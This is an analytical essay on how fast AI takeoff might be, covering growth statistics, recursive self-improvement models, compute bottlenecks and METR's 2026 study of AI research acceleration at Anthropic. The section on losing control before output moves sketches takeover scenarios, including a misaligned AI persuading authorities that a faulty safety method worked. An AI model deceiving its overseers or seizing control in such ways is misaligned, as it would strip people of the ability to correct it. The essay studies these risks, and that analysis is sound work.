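Growth of 10% in 2035 would be extraordinary, but it wouldn't meet Christiano's condition, because at that rate output would take until 2042 to double. Christiano also expects an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling, and 10% growth is just fast enough to double output in eight years.

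Whether the takeoff is slow therefore depends on how quickly growth rises after 2035. If growth climbs by a similar proportion each year, through roughly 15%, 23%, 37% and 59%, to reach 100% in 2040, output triples in the four years before the first one-year doubling, so the takeoff is clearly slow. If growth instead goes from 7% in 2033 to 8% in 2034, 10% in 2035, 29% in 2036 and 100% in 2037, output rises by only about 64% in the four years before the one-year doubling, and the takeoff is fast. As a rule of thumb, the four-year doubling comes first as long as the growth rate at most doubles each year.

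The steady path counts as slow because building robots takes years, which spreads out the acceleration. Even so, Sevilla and Edelman expect growth of at least 30% a year once AI can do every job.

Even the 10% figure may be too high. One of the two speakers offers a rule of thumb that automating 1% of all tasks in a year adds about one percentage point to that year's growth, though the other is unsure about it. Fully remote tasks take up 30% of American working time. By this rule, automating them evenly over a decade would add three points to each year's growth, bringing it to about 5%. To reach 10%, AI would have to take over about 8% of all tasks every year, and at that pace the remote tasks would run out in less than four years.

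### What AI adds to output now

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, estimated how much the AI boom has changed the American economy. He used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the actual economy with one in which spending on data centres and their equipment had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend.

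By the third quarter of 2026, the extra spending had reached 1.3% of US gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces). Furman assumes that 75% of it went on imports, which don't count towards American output. On that assumption, the build-out had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. The stock market boom, which makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend, brings the total to about 0.6%.

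The 0.3% is the total effect since mid-2024, or less than 0.15 percentage points of growth a year. For the world economy to double in four years, annual growth would have to be about 16 percentage points higher than it is now, more than a hundred times that yearly effect.

Furman's estimate also covers only the money people spend because of AI, while the takeoff debate is about the work AI does. Furman thinks higher productivity is beginning to increase what the economy can produce, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, are more doubtful. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, they conclude that AI has had only a small effect on productivity growth so far, and that the recent pickup in that growth probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

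Furman's forecast is also far below the steady path. In July he told a Chinese reporter that he expects US productivity growth to rise from 1.5% a year to around 2.5%, not the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine (冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, "Has AI really raised productivity?").

But today's small numbers are weak evidence about 2035. Furman divides companies into three groups. Some have hired people to work out how to use AI but haven't yet benefited, which lowers their productivity. Most have barely started. Perhaps a tenth have learned to use AI well and gained a lot. If the other companies catch up, productivity could rise considerably even without better models. Earlier technologies such as electric motors and computers also required costly reorganisation before they raised productivity.

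### Why steady AI growth can look sudden in the totals

A small part of the economy can grow very fast for years without noticeably changing the total. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) uses the electricity consumption of American data centres to estimate how much AI computing they do, then values that computing at the rental price of the chips. By this method, US spending on AI compute was $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, growing about 2.4-fold a year. *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (2026), a policy brief by the same economists, puts the output of the whole American AI sector at about $250 billion in 2025, less than 1% of the economy.

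As a simple example of such a sector continuing to grow, suppose the rest of the economy produces 100 units and grows 3% a year, while AI produces a quarter of a unit and triples its output every year. Suppose also that total output is the sum of the two.

| Year | Rest of the economy | AI | Total | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 0.25 | 100.3 | – |
| 1 | 103.0 | 0.75 | 103.8 | 3.5% |
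| 2 | 106.1 | 2.25 | 108.3 | 4.4% |
| 3 | 109.3 | 6.75 | 116.0 | 7.1% |
| 4 | 112.6 | 20.25 | 132.8 | 14% |
| 5 | 115.9 | 60.75 | 176.7 | 33% |
| 6 | 119.4 | 182.25 | 301.7 | 71% |
| 7 | 123.0 | 546.75 | 669.7 | 122% |

The AI sector grows at the same rate throughout, yet growth in total output rises from 4.4% to 71% in four years. An economist who looked only at total output would see little unusual until the third year. If the AI sector started at a third of the size, the surge would come about a year later but be just as sharp.

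This takeoff barely counts as slow by Christiano's definition. The first one-year doubling begins about halfway through the sixth year, when AI produces nearly as much as the rest of the economy. Over the four years before that, total output grows about 2.2-fold, just above the doubling the definition requires. If AI's output quadrupled each year, the one-year doubling would begin when AI produced only half as much as the rest of the economy, and total output would have risen by just two-thirds in the previous four years. The takeoff counts as slow only if AI's output grows less than about 3.2-fold a year.

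Whether AI is growing faster than this threshold depends on the measure. Spending on AI compute has grown more slowly, at 2.4-fold a year. Korinek and McKelvey also calculate quality-adjusted growth, which was more than 20-fold a year in 2024 and 2025, largely because the price of a given level of AI performance fell by about 94% a year. They acknowledge that higher test scores may not produce a proportional increase in economic value. While AI is a small input to the economy, spending is probably the better guide to its effect on total output. If AI could replace people at everything, the quality-adjusted figure would matter more.

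The example also assumes that AI and people work separately. In practice each makes the other more productive, so total output should start rising earlier and more gently than in the table. Christiano gave about a 30% chance that one form of this, with AI doing short tasks and people managing long ones, would be enough to make takeoff unambiguously slow. Others think the effect is weak because the very large gain comes only when people leave the process entirely.

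Christiano later raised his probability of a fast takeoff, by his own definition, from 30% when he wrote the essay to 40–50%. But he put most of that probability on cases close to the line between slow and fast. Two economies with almost identical histories can fall on opposite sides of that line, which is a good reason not to make too much of whether a takeoff counts as slow or fast.

Another weakness of output statistics is that an enormous difference in technology can barely affect them if something else remains scarce. Suppose the goods that make up half of people's spending become ten times cheaper to produce, and the rest don't change. The same shopping basket then costs 55% of what it did. If those goods become 10,000 times cheaper, the basket still costs about 50%.

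### Could people lose control before output moves?

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has a more basic objection to measuring takeoff by economic output. He cares about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. AI's abilities take time to produce economic growth, while an AI takeover might depend on different abilities and take less time.

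A takeover could come before AI speeds up the whole economy, partly because of cost. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than people at a great many jobs, but a single system that costs $1 million a day could still be worth running to advise a political faction. A takeover could also be quicker. An industrial boom requires companies to design robots, test them and build factories, while Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years.

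An AI that its developers had failed to align with human goals might not need to conquer anything if it could help persuade the authorities that a faulty safety method had worked, as many respected people already believed. Governments could also keep their best AI for themselves in a kind of cold war, so that it changed the balance of power without much affecting the economy.

Yudkowsky similarly argues that regulation can limit AI's economic effect. People can already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the remaining time goes on trials, approval and manufacturing, so AI that designed one in an hour would add almost nothing to output.

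Christiano's definition can also count a takeoff as slow when people have almost no time to react. Kokotajlo imagines a government that gathers most of a country's computers to build an AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. The AI is clever enough to outmanoeuvre its opponents but too expensive to do ordinary jobs. It gains control quickly, but the economy then takes years to speed up, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition.

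Kokotajlo would rather define a slow takeoff as one in which smaller failures give warning of larger ones, many different AI systems and developers are involved, and people are widely alarmed before the critical period. These conditions are harder to measure than output, but they better capture why a slow takeoff is valuable.

Christiano still expected output to accelerate first. He argued that companies would develop AI products much faster than they had developed earlier products, so they could use each generation in the months or years before a much better one arrived.

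Kokotajlo also pointed out that European empires ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, before world output had visibly left its old trend. Christiano replied that growth was already remarkably fast in the conquering countries. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500 and 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700. Even the lower rate, sustained from 5000 BC to AD 1000, would have multiplied a population about 4,000-fold, while common estimates of actual growth in that period are nearer 50-fold. Kokotajlo accepted that output in the leading countries is a better measure than world output, and that the example supported his view less than he had thought.

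He also agreed that AI companies' share prices are a better signal than GDP, because investors try to look ahead. Furman finds that seven companies tied to the AI build-out already account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

The objection also matters on the steady path. Around 2030, AI could already be very capable while rich economies grow at only about 4% a year. A government that waited for double-digit growth before worrying about losing control of AI could be relying on the wrong signal.

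### Have past doublings followed the pattern?

Kokotajlo is also the corresponding author of AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), which tests Christiano's pattern against history. For each time world output doubled in n years, the paper checks whether an earlier doubling, completed before those n years began, had taken 4n years or less. If the pattern had always held, a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition would be unprecedented.

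The pattern has nearly always held, with two apparent exceptions. World output doubled in the thousand years from 4000 to 3000 BC, but it had never before doubled within 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, a period that coincides with the beginning of farming, with no sign of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. The doubling in the 300 years after 1300 is nearly a third exception, because output had not doubled in the previous 1,200 years, but it had doubled within an earlier span of that length.

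The Industrial Revolution fits the pattern, which supports Christiano. But the spread of farming was a comparably large change in how people live, and it apparently doesn't fit. With only two transformations of that size, there is little historical reason to rule out a fast takeoff. The ancient figures are also very uncertain. AI Impacts took its data from Wikipedia, and the earliest estimates are thousands of years apart, so a gradual acceleration between them would be easy to miss.

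### Smooth scaling can also be short

Progress in a "slow" takeoff is smooth, but it can still be quick. The steady path takes eight years only under particular assumptions. If the gap were two orders of magnitude and effective compute grew tenfold each year, crossing it would take two years, and every model along the way could still fall exactly on the trend line.

Such a takeoff could even end in 2035. AI might reach 20% at the start of 2033, later than the steady path assumes, and 100% at the start of 2035. Companies would have two years to use the intermediate systems. If the world economy had grown 3% a year until 2033, it would have to grow about 37% a year in 2033 and 2034 for output to double over the four years before full cognitive automation.

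## Could automated AI research make the steady path fast?

On the steady path, people do most of the research that makes AI more efficient, and effective compute grows at a fairly constant rate. If AI took over that research, each software improvement would also add AI researchers to work on the next one. Going from automating a fifth of cognitive work to automating all of it might then take one or two years, compared with about eight on the steady path.

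The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that even if AI could do all AI research as cheaply as people, progress might slow down because good ideas become harder to find, or because the research needs something that AI can't supply. The paper calls an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep speeding up its own progress with no growth in chips, human researchers or other outside inputs. A software intelligence explosion would be self-sustaining in this sense.

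### How fast would the loop run?

Suppose AI does all the research on AI software and its company gets no new chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so the next doubling takes more research than the last. Progress speeds up only if it takes less than twice as much.

Researchers summarise this balance in a single number, *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort (all the research on the problem so far) doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling the cumulative effort makes the software four times as efficient.

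Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. The AI workforce is also twice as productive after each doubling, so the next one takes 2^(1/*r*) / 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long. The table shows the resulting times if the first doubling takes three months. The fourth column gives the time for a 10,000-fold gain, the four orders of magnitude that separated 20% from 100% automation in the earlier worked example.

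| *r* | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for a 10,000-fold gain | Time for infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 35% longer | 37 years | Infinite |
| 1 | 2 times | The same | 40 months | Infinite |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 11% shorter | 22 months | About 27 months |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 29% shorter | 10 months | About 10 months |

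The last column is the sum of the doubling times. With *r* = 1.2, the doublings take 3 months, 2.7 months, 2.4 months and so on, and the total approaches but never exceeds 3 / (1 − 0.89), or about 27 months.

When *r* is near 1, small differences in it greatly change how long software alone would take to close the gap. It would take less than two years at 1.2, but far longer than the steady path at 0.7. This comparison slightly understates progress at low values of *r*, because companies would keep adding chips.

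Progress can still speed up greatly for a while when *r* is below 1. Suppose human researchers double efficiency every ten months, and AI then takes over and achieves the next doubling in one month. With *r* = 0.7, each further doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so it takes about eight doublings for progress to slow to its old pace. Those eight doublings take 28 months, compared with nearly seven years at the old pace.

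The doubling rule also assumes that researchers don't duplicate one another's work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, allows for duplication with the same equation as GATE, in which software efficiency, *S*, grows at a rate proportional to *S*^(−φ) × *R*^λ, where *R* is research effort. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, *R* is proportional to *S*. The growth rate is then proportional to *S*^(λ − φ), so it rises as software improves if λ is greater than φ. This is the same condition as *r* > 1, because *r* equals λ/φ. But duplication makes λ less than 1, which weakens the acceleration. If *r* is 1.2 and λ is 0.5, each doubling is only 6% shorter than the last, and the infinite series of doublings takes 53 months instead of 27.

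### Why progress would never become infinite

Taken literally, the table implies that AI becomes infinitely efficient after 10 months if *r* is 2. By the twentieth doubling, the AI researchers would have about three hours to think of an improvement, test it, build it into a new system and deploy it.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* defines the generation time as the time it takes to go round the loop once. Its main mathematical result is that progress can become infinite by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each round takes at least a week, for example, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, so if each round's gain is finite, total progress by then is finite too.

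Growth could still be faster than exponential. One equation in the essay produces growth in which the exponent grows exponentially, yet the curve never becomes vertical. So a minimum generation time doesn't make takeoff slow by any ordinary standard. If ten rounds each took a week and doubled efficiency, AI would become about a thousand times more efficient in ten weeks.

Software also has a limit. Any task presumably takes some minimum number of operations, and the curve flattens as algorithms approach that minimum. The essay expresses doubt that anyone in the field really expects capability to become infinite. Takeoff depends on how far AI gets before one of these limits slows it.

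### What did Forethought estimate?

Researchers can estimate *r* from historical data by comparing the growth rates of software efficiency and cumulative research effort. If efficiency doubles every 8 months and cumulative effort doubles every 12, *r* is 1.5.

Computer vision provides a fairly long record. The compute needed for a given score on ImageNet, a standard test of how well AI identifies what is in an image, halved about every nine months. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), a Forethought study, used such data to produce a central estimate of 1.2 for *r*, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. An earlier Forethought study by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, which covered several areas of software, gave a range of 1 to 4.

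Davidson and Houlden then estimated the size of the explosion. Besides *r*, their model depends on how much faster software progress becomes when AI first takes over the research (2 to 32 times) and how much room for improvement remains (6 to 16 orders of magnitude). They ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges.

They estimated about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, but only about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. A "year of progress" means a year at the recent pace, including the gains from extra chips, so three years amount to roughly three orders of magnitude of effective compute.

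GATE's rule of thumb implies that, if the gap is four orders of magnitude, AI would need three of them to go from 40% of cognitive tasks to all of them. If AI research became fully automated when AI could do about 40% of cognitive work, AI would cross the second half of the gap in less than a year, which would make the steady path a fast takeoff on Davidson's measure.

The estimate of how far software can improve is particularly weak. Its author interviewed people about how algorithms might become more efficient than the human brain and asked them to guess the size of the gains. In a discussion on LessWrong, he agreed it was fair to say that the true uncertainty is much wider than the model's range and that the model should therefore give more weight to very dramatic explosions.

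Estimates of *r* from other fields are inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists central values of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for another study of computer vision and 1.89 for language models. All three have wide ranges, and the ranges for chess and vision include 1. The estimates also describe a period when people did the research and had more compute every year, whereas a software intelligence explosion would have to continue without more compute.

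### Can AI researchers make progress without more experiments?

AI research requires experiments as well as ideas. A researcher who thinks of a better training method has to try it on a model to see whether the model improves. A company with a million automated researchers and the same number of chips as before would have far more ideas, but could not run many more experiments.

How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is well above 1, more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions. For example, once every taxi has a driver, hiring more drivers achieves nothing.

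*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the first estimate of this elasticity for leading AI companies. In the baseline model, compute and research labour are strong substitutes, so the loop could speed up without more chips. A second model accounts for the increasing compute needed for experiments at the scale of the largest models. There, σ is about 0, and more AI researchers alone might achieve very little. The data on research compute and wages are too limited to show which model is right.

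AI researchers could use less compute on experiments by testing ideas on small models, abandoning bad runs early and thinking harder about which experiments are worth running. More efficient software also reduces the compute that many experiments need, because a company can train a model of a given ability with fewer operations.

The main difficulty is that small experiments can give misleading results. One study, which Tadepalli uses as a low estimate of efficiency progress, retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. It accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A factor of about 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale, and only the remaining factor of about 2.6 would have helped small models just as much. If only that smaller factor counted, *r* would be about 0.1, and the loop would stop almost at once.

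That is probably too pessimistic. A company that automated its research in 2027 or 2028 would already have enormous amounts of compute, so it could use new methods that only work on large models. But it would lose the gains that come from applying old methods to ever-larger models, and testing new methods would still be very expensive.

This objection is the hardest to dismiss, because a reasonable change in the model completely changes the answer. That sensitivity is also why experiments at AI companies would be so informative. For example, a company could give some research teams much more AI labour but no more compute for experiments, and measure how much faster they progressed.

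### Would the slowest remaining task hold everything back?

AI might become very good at coding but remain mediocre at choosing research problems. People would then have to choose the problems, and their speed would limit the whole project. Economists call this a weak-link problem.

Tadepalli, a researcher at GovAI, calculates how much it could matter. The model treats AI research as GATE treats the economy, as many tasks that depend on one another, and assumes that human researchers move to whatever AI can't yet do. If people must still do a share *h* of the tasks, then even unlimited AI labour can raise research output by at most this factor:

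1 / *h*^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily the output of one task can replace that of another. The table gives the maximum speed-up for σ = 0, where no task's output can replace another's, and for σ = 0.61, the central value Tadepalli takes from GATE.

| Share of research tasks left to people | Maximum speed-up, σ = 0 | Maximum speed-up, σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 10% | 10 times | About 370 times |
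| 1% | 100 times | About 130,000 times |

Weak links can therefore be a serious obstacle when AI does half the research but a minor one when it does 99%. Even in the worst case, automating 90% of the tasks could make research ten times faster. But the loop sustains itself only if the human share keeps shrinking quickly enough.

To estimate how quickly AI will take over the research work still left to people, Tadepalli uses the "time horizon" published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that AI completes half the time. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of the 96 tasks in METR's test suite that professionals had timed, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining work.

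On these figures, AI is becoming capable of new tasks more than three times as fast as a software intelligence explosion requires, even though Tadepalli attributes less than half of the growth in time horizons to software. But the 60% is uncertain. Tadepalli's range runs from about 30% to 73%, and METR's tasks are tests with clear ends, which suit AI better than deciding what a laboratory should work on for the next six months.

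### Are cheaper AI researchers also better ones?

In the simple loop, doubling AI's efficiency is the same as doubling the number of researchers. Tadepalli points out that, oddly, some number of first-year computer science students would then have to do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* similarly notes that such models describe an explosion of efficiency or labour and leave out any gain in intelligence.

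Tadepalli separates efficiency, the amount of research AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, research is still held up by the tasks that people have to finish, however much work AI can do on the rest. Improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks.

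Surprisingly, efficiency seems more likely than capability to slow progress. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff at the leading companies about 2.4-fold, which gives an *r* of 1.07 for efficiency. At that value, each doubling takes only 4% less time than the one before. The 95% range is 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, *r* is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

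Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli stresses that this isn't a 49% chance of an explosion, because the ranges only represent the spread of published evidence. The finding that efficiency is the tighter constraint is more robust, as it held in 80% of the simulations.

The model has important gaps, some of which make an explosion look too easy and others too hard. It leaves out compute for experiments, so it doesn't address the previous objection. But it also excludes complete automation of research. If AI became much better than any person at choosing research directions, the model would count this only as higher efficiency on that task, although better choices might speed up the whole project.

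Another version of this objection is that AI might get better at AI research without getting better at much else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as improving an AI system's score on a research benchmark, from the broad ones that most jobs require. Narrow capabilities could accelerate with little effect on the economy. AI might also become very good at some kinds of algorithmic improvement but not others, in which case the feedback loop would stall. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger.

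The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects narrow progress to become general. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he argues that AI research is unusually easy to measure. Researchers can check how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters a new video game or how many open mathematical problems it solves. Methods that help with one task also tend to help with others. Researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, for translation, and it also proved good at generating images.

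One critic replied that most of the work is choosing a good measure and collecting the data needed to improve on it. Patel accepts that data matter a great deal. In a study he did with a student, better data explained more of the improvement in text-prediction training between 2019 and 2026 than better network designs did. But public datasets improved mainly because researchers filtered them better and generated better artificial text. Machine-learning researchers can do this without expertise in other fields, so automated researchers might be able to do it too.

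This is a good answer for training on text, but it is less convincing for jobs whose results nobody can check quickly or cheaply, such as managing a factory for ten years. By Patel's own account, current AI can solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics but still can't replace a video editor. Patel expects faster AI research to close this gap by finding more general ways to learn, which would require more than improving scores on existing tests.

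### How much would testing in the physical world slow things down?

Intelligence doesn't make cells divide faster. If an AI needs to know whether a new material cracks after a year of use, thinking faster won't shorten the test, although a good simulation might make it unnecessary.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates this problem. An agent tests hypotheses one at a time, choosing from a list in which most are useless. A more intelligent agent is more likely to choose a useful hypothesis, but its tests take just as long. If a digital test takes 1 unit of time and a physical test takes 100, an agent that always chooses the best available hypothesis needs 9.4 units to finish with digital tests and 902 with physical ones.

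Luuk, a scientist at the drug company Pfizer, also finds that intelligence gives a large advantage only when there are many bad hypotheses to avoid. In the simulations, a "superintelligent" agent was at most 8.9 times as fast as an ordinary one. When most hypotheses were useful, it was 1.8 times as fast.

The simulation illustrates the argument more than it tests it, because Luuk chose the 100-fold difference in testing time. Its agents also can't run many tests in parallel or invent quicker ones. Still, some minimum testing time seems unavoidable. Luuk gives the example of the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists predicted in 1964 but didn't detect until 2012, because they first had to build a machine that could detect it.

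The objection is weaker for AI research, since most of the experiments run on computers. Luuk accepts that trial and error can be very fast when the work is purely digital. But training a large model can take weeks or months, and this generation time sets a similar limit on the speed of the software loop. To go faster, AI would have to learn more from short runs or improve existing models without retraining them from scratch.

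The need for physical testing is a much better reason to doubt that a software intelligence explosion would transform medicine or manufacturing within weeks than to doubt that AI could quickly automate cognitive work. AI might go from automating research to automating all cognitive work in a year, even if drugs still had to go through trials and companies still had to build robots.

### What if the loop needs chips, factories and robots?

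AI can also improve itself through hardware. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, describe one loop in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots build more chip factories. They argue that these loops could lead to an intelligence explosion even if software improvements ran out early.

Both loops would start more slowly than the software loop, because a better chip has to be designed, tested and manufactured before it can be used. A chip factory takes about two years to build. If each round of expansion took that long and doubled the number of factories, ten rounds would take 20 years. The software loop with *r* = 1.2 would produce an even larger gain in 22 months.

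The industrial loop could speed up once robots can build factories and more robots. Davidson and colleagues think it could eventually become very fast. They see room for perhaps 20 to 30 orders of magnitude more effective compute before these loops reach physical limits, so a slow start wouldn't necessarily mean a small explosion.

There are also good economic reasons to take the industrial loop seriously. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review by Trammell and Korinek (2023, last revised in 2025), finds that automating research alone might not cause explosive growth. It also finds that automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, even if people still did the research.

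People are currently the scarce input, so if a company doubles its machines but not its workers, output less than doubles. Once machines can do all the work, doubling the machines also doubles the workforce. If each robot could build one more robot a year, the number of robots would double every year without any new technology. If robots also became better at building robots, the growth rate would rise.

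Land and natural resources would still limit growth, but perhaps not by much for a long time. They account for less than 5% of income today, and people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, with a land share of 5%, technological progress of 1% a year would support economic growth of 1.5% a year before full automation and about 20% a year after it, which is about the speed of Christiano's slow takeoff.

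The industrial loop could also follow the software loop. If software improved rapidly until a shortage of compute for experiments slowed it down, AI would already be doing much of the world's cognitive work, and companies would have a strong incentive to use it to design chips and robots. Full cognitive automation could then arrive years before 2035, but full automation would still take longer because the factories would have to be built.

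## What do the measurements of 2026 show about acceleration?

The best evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research comes from a study of Anthropic by METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon measurements. Anthropic gave METR access to its internal records on 12 August 2026. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time researchers studied them for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason.

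If that is right, the feedback loop between AI and AI research is already running, though it may not be strong enough to sustain itself. But the estimate covers only one company, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the public version.

### How METR measured the pace

METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, employee surveys, and Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was helping. It did not try out the unreleased models itself.

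The public evidence for acceleration comes mainly from the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into a single score. Anthropic calculates its own version. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

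The interval makes this estimate look more certain than it is. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, an acceleration that would hardly matter, to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

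Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate also falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Anthropic progressed rather slowly before late 2025, so part of the increase may just be Anthropic catching up with its rivals.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the data from public models alone could reflect a single jump in progress with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, with the pace otherwise unchanged. When the newer, unreleased internal models are included, a lasting change in pace looks more plausible than a single jump.

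*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos step, gives reasons why such a step could be misleading. Mythos Preview may have used more compute than Anthropic's trend would predict, in which case later models might return to a slower pace. Anthropic may also optimise more heavily for the tests in its own index, which would inflate its scores compared with Epoch AI's. METR could check the internal compute figures, which helped with the first problem, but it couldn't rule out the second.

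METR's conclusion that the pace of progress has roughly doubled combines a fragile public estimate with private evidence. Most of the team agreed with it, though METR said that a true figure of 1.3 times or 3 times would not have been surprising. The conclusion applies only to tasks that a person can specify clearly and that a computer or a language model can grade. METR doesn't know how well it carries over to messier work.

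### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed a lot in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It had no decisive evidence for this figure, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the causes. One researcher said that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

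People can also accelerate AI progress by finding a better method. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to the history of four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. This supports METR's view that progress has sped up, but acceleration alone doesn't prove that AI is doing the research.

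METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of compute or data, that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's understanding that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. However, Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon.

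Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks, saying the details could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR could say where a redaction mattered to its conclusions, but it admitted readers have to rely on its judgement more than they should.

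There is some reason to trust that judgement over the company's public statements. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. In August the company publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, it gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

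### From doubled progress to tenfold faster researchers

Doubling overall progress may require a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates in three steps that this speed-up would be about tenfold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

The first step separates the contributions of software and chips. If training compute grows by *c* orders of magnitude a year and software efficiency by *s*, effective compute grows by *c* + *s*. If AI doubles that growth rate by improving software alone, software efficiency has to grow by 2*s* + *c* a year, which is 2 + *c*/*s* times its old rate. Software must therefore improve three times as fast as before if chips and software contributed equally, and 2.5 times as fast if chips contributed half as much as software.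 Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

The second step separates researchers from the compute they use for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important:

rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.5 × (experiment compute)^0.5

If experiment compute grows no faster than before, doubling the rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. These multiples depend heavily on the exponents, so this table shows how much faster researchers would have to work with different exponents for labour, with the exponent for compute making up the rest.

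| Weight of labour | Software progress 2 times as fast | 2.5 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 3.7 times | 4.8 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 6 times | 9 times |
| 0.3 | 10 times | 21 times | 39 times |

The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. When research goes faster, researchers also use up the easy improvements faster, so they need a growing amount of help to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months the speed-up has to be about tenfold, though it could be substantially more or less.

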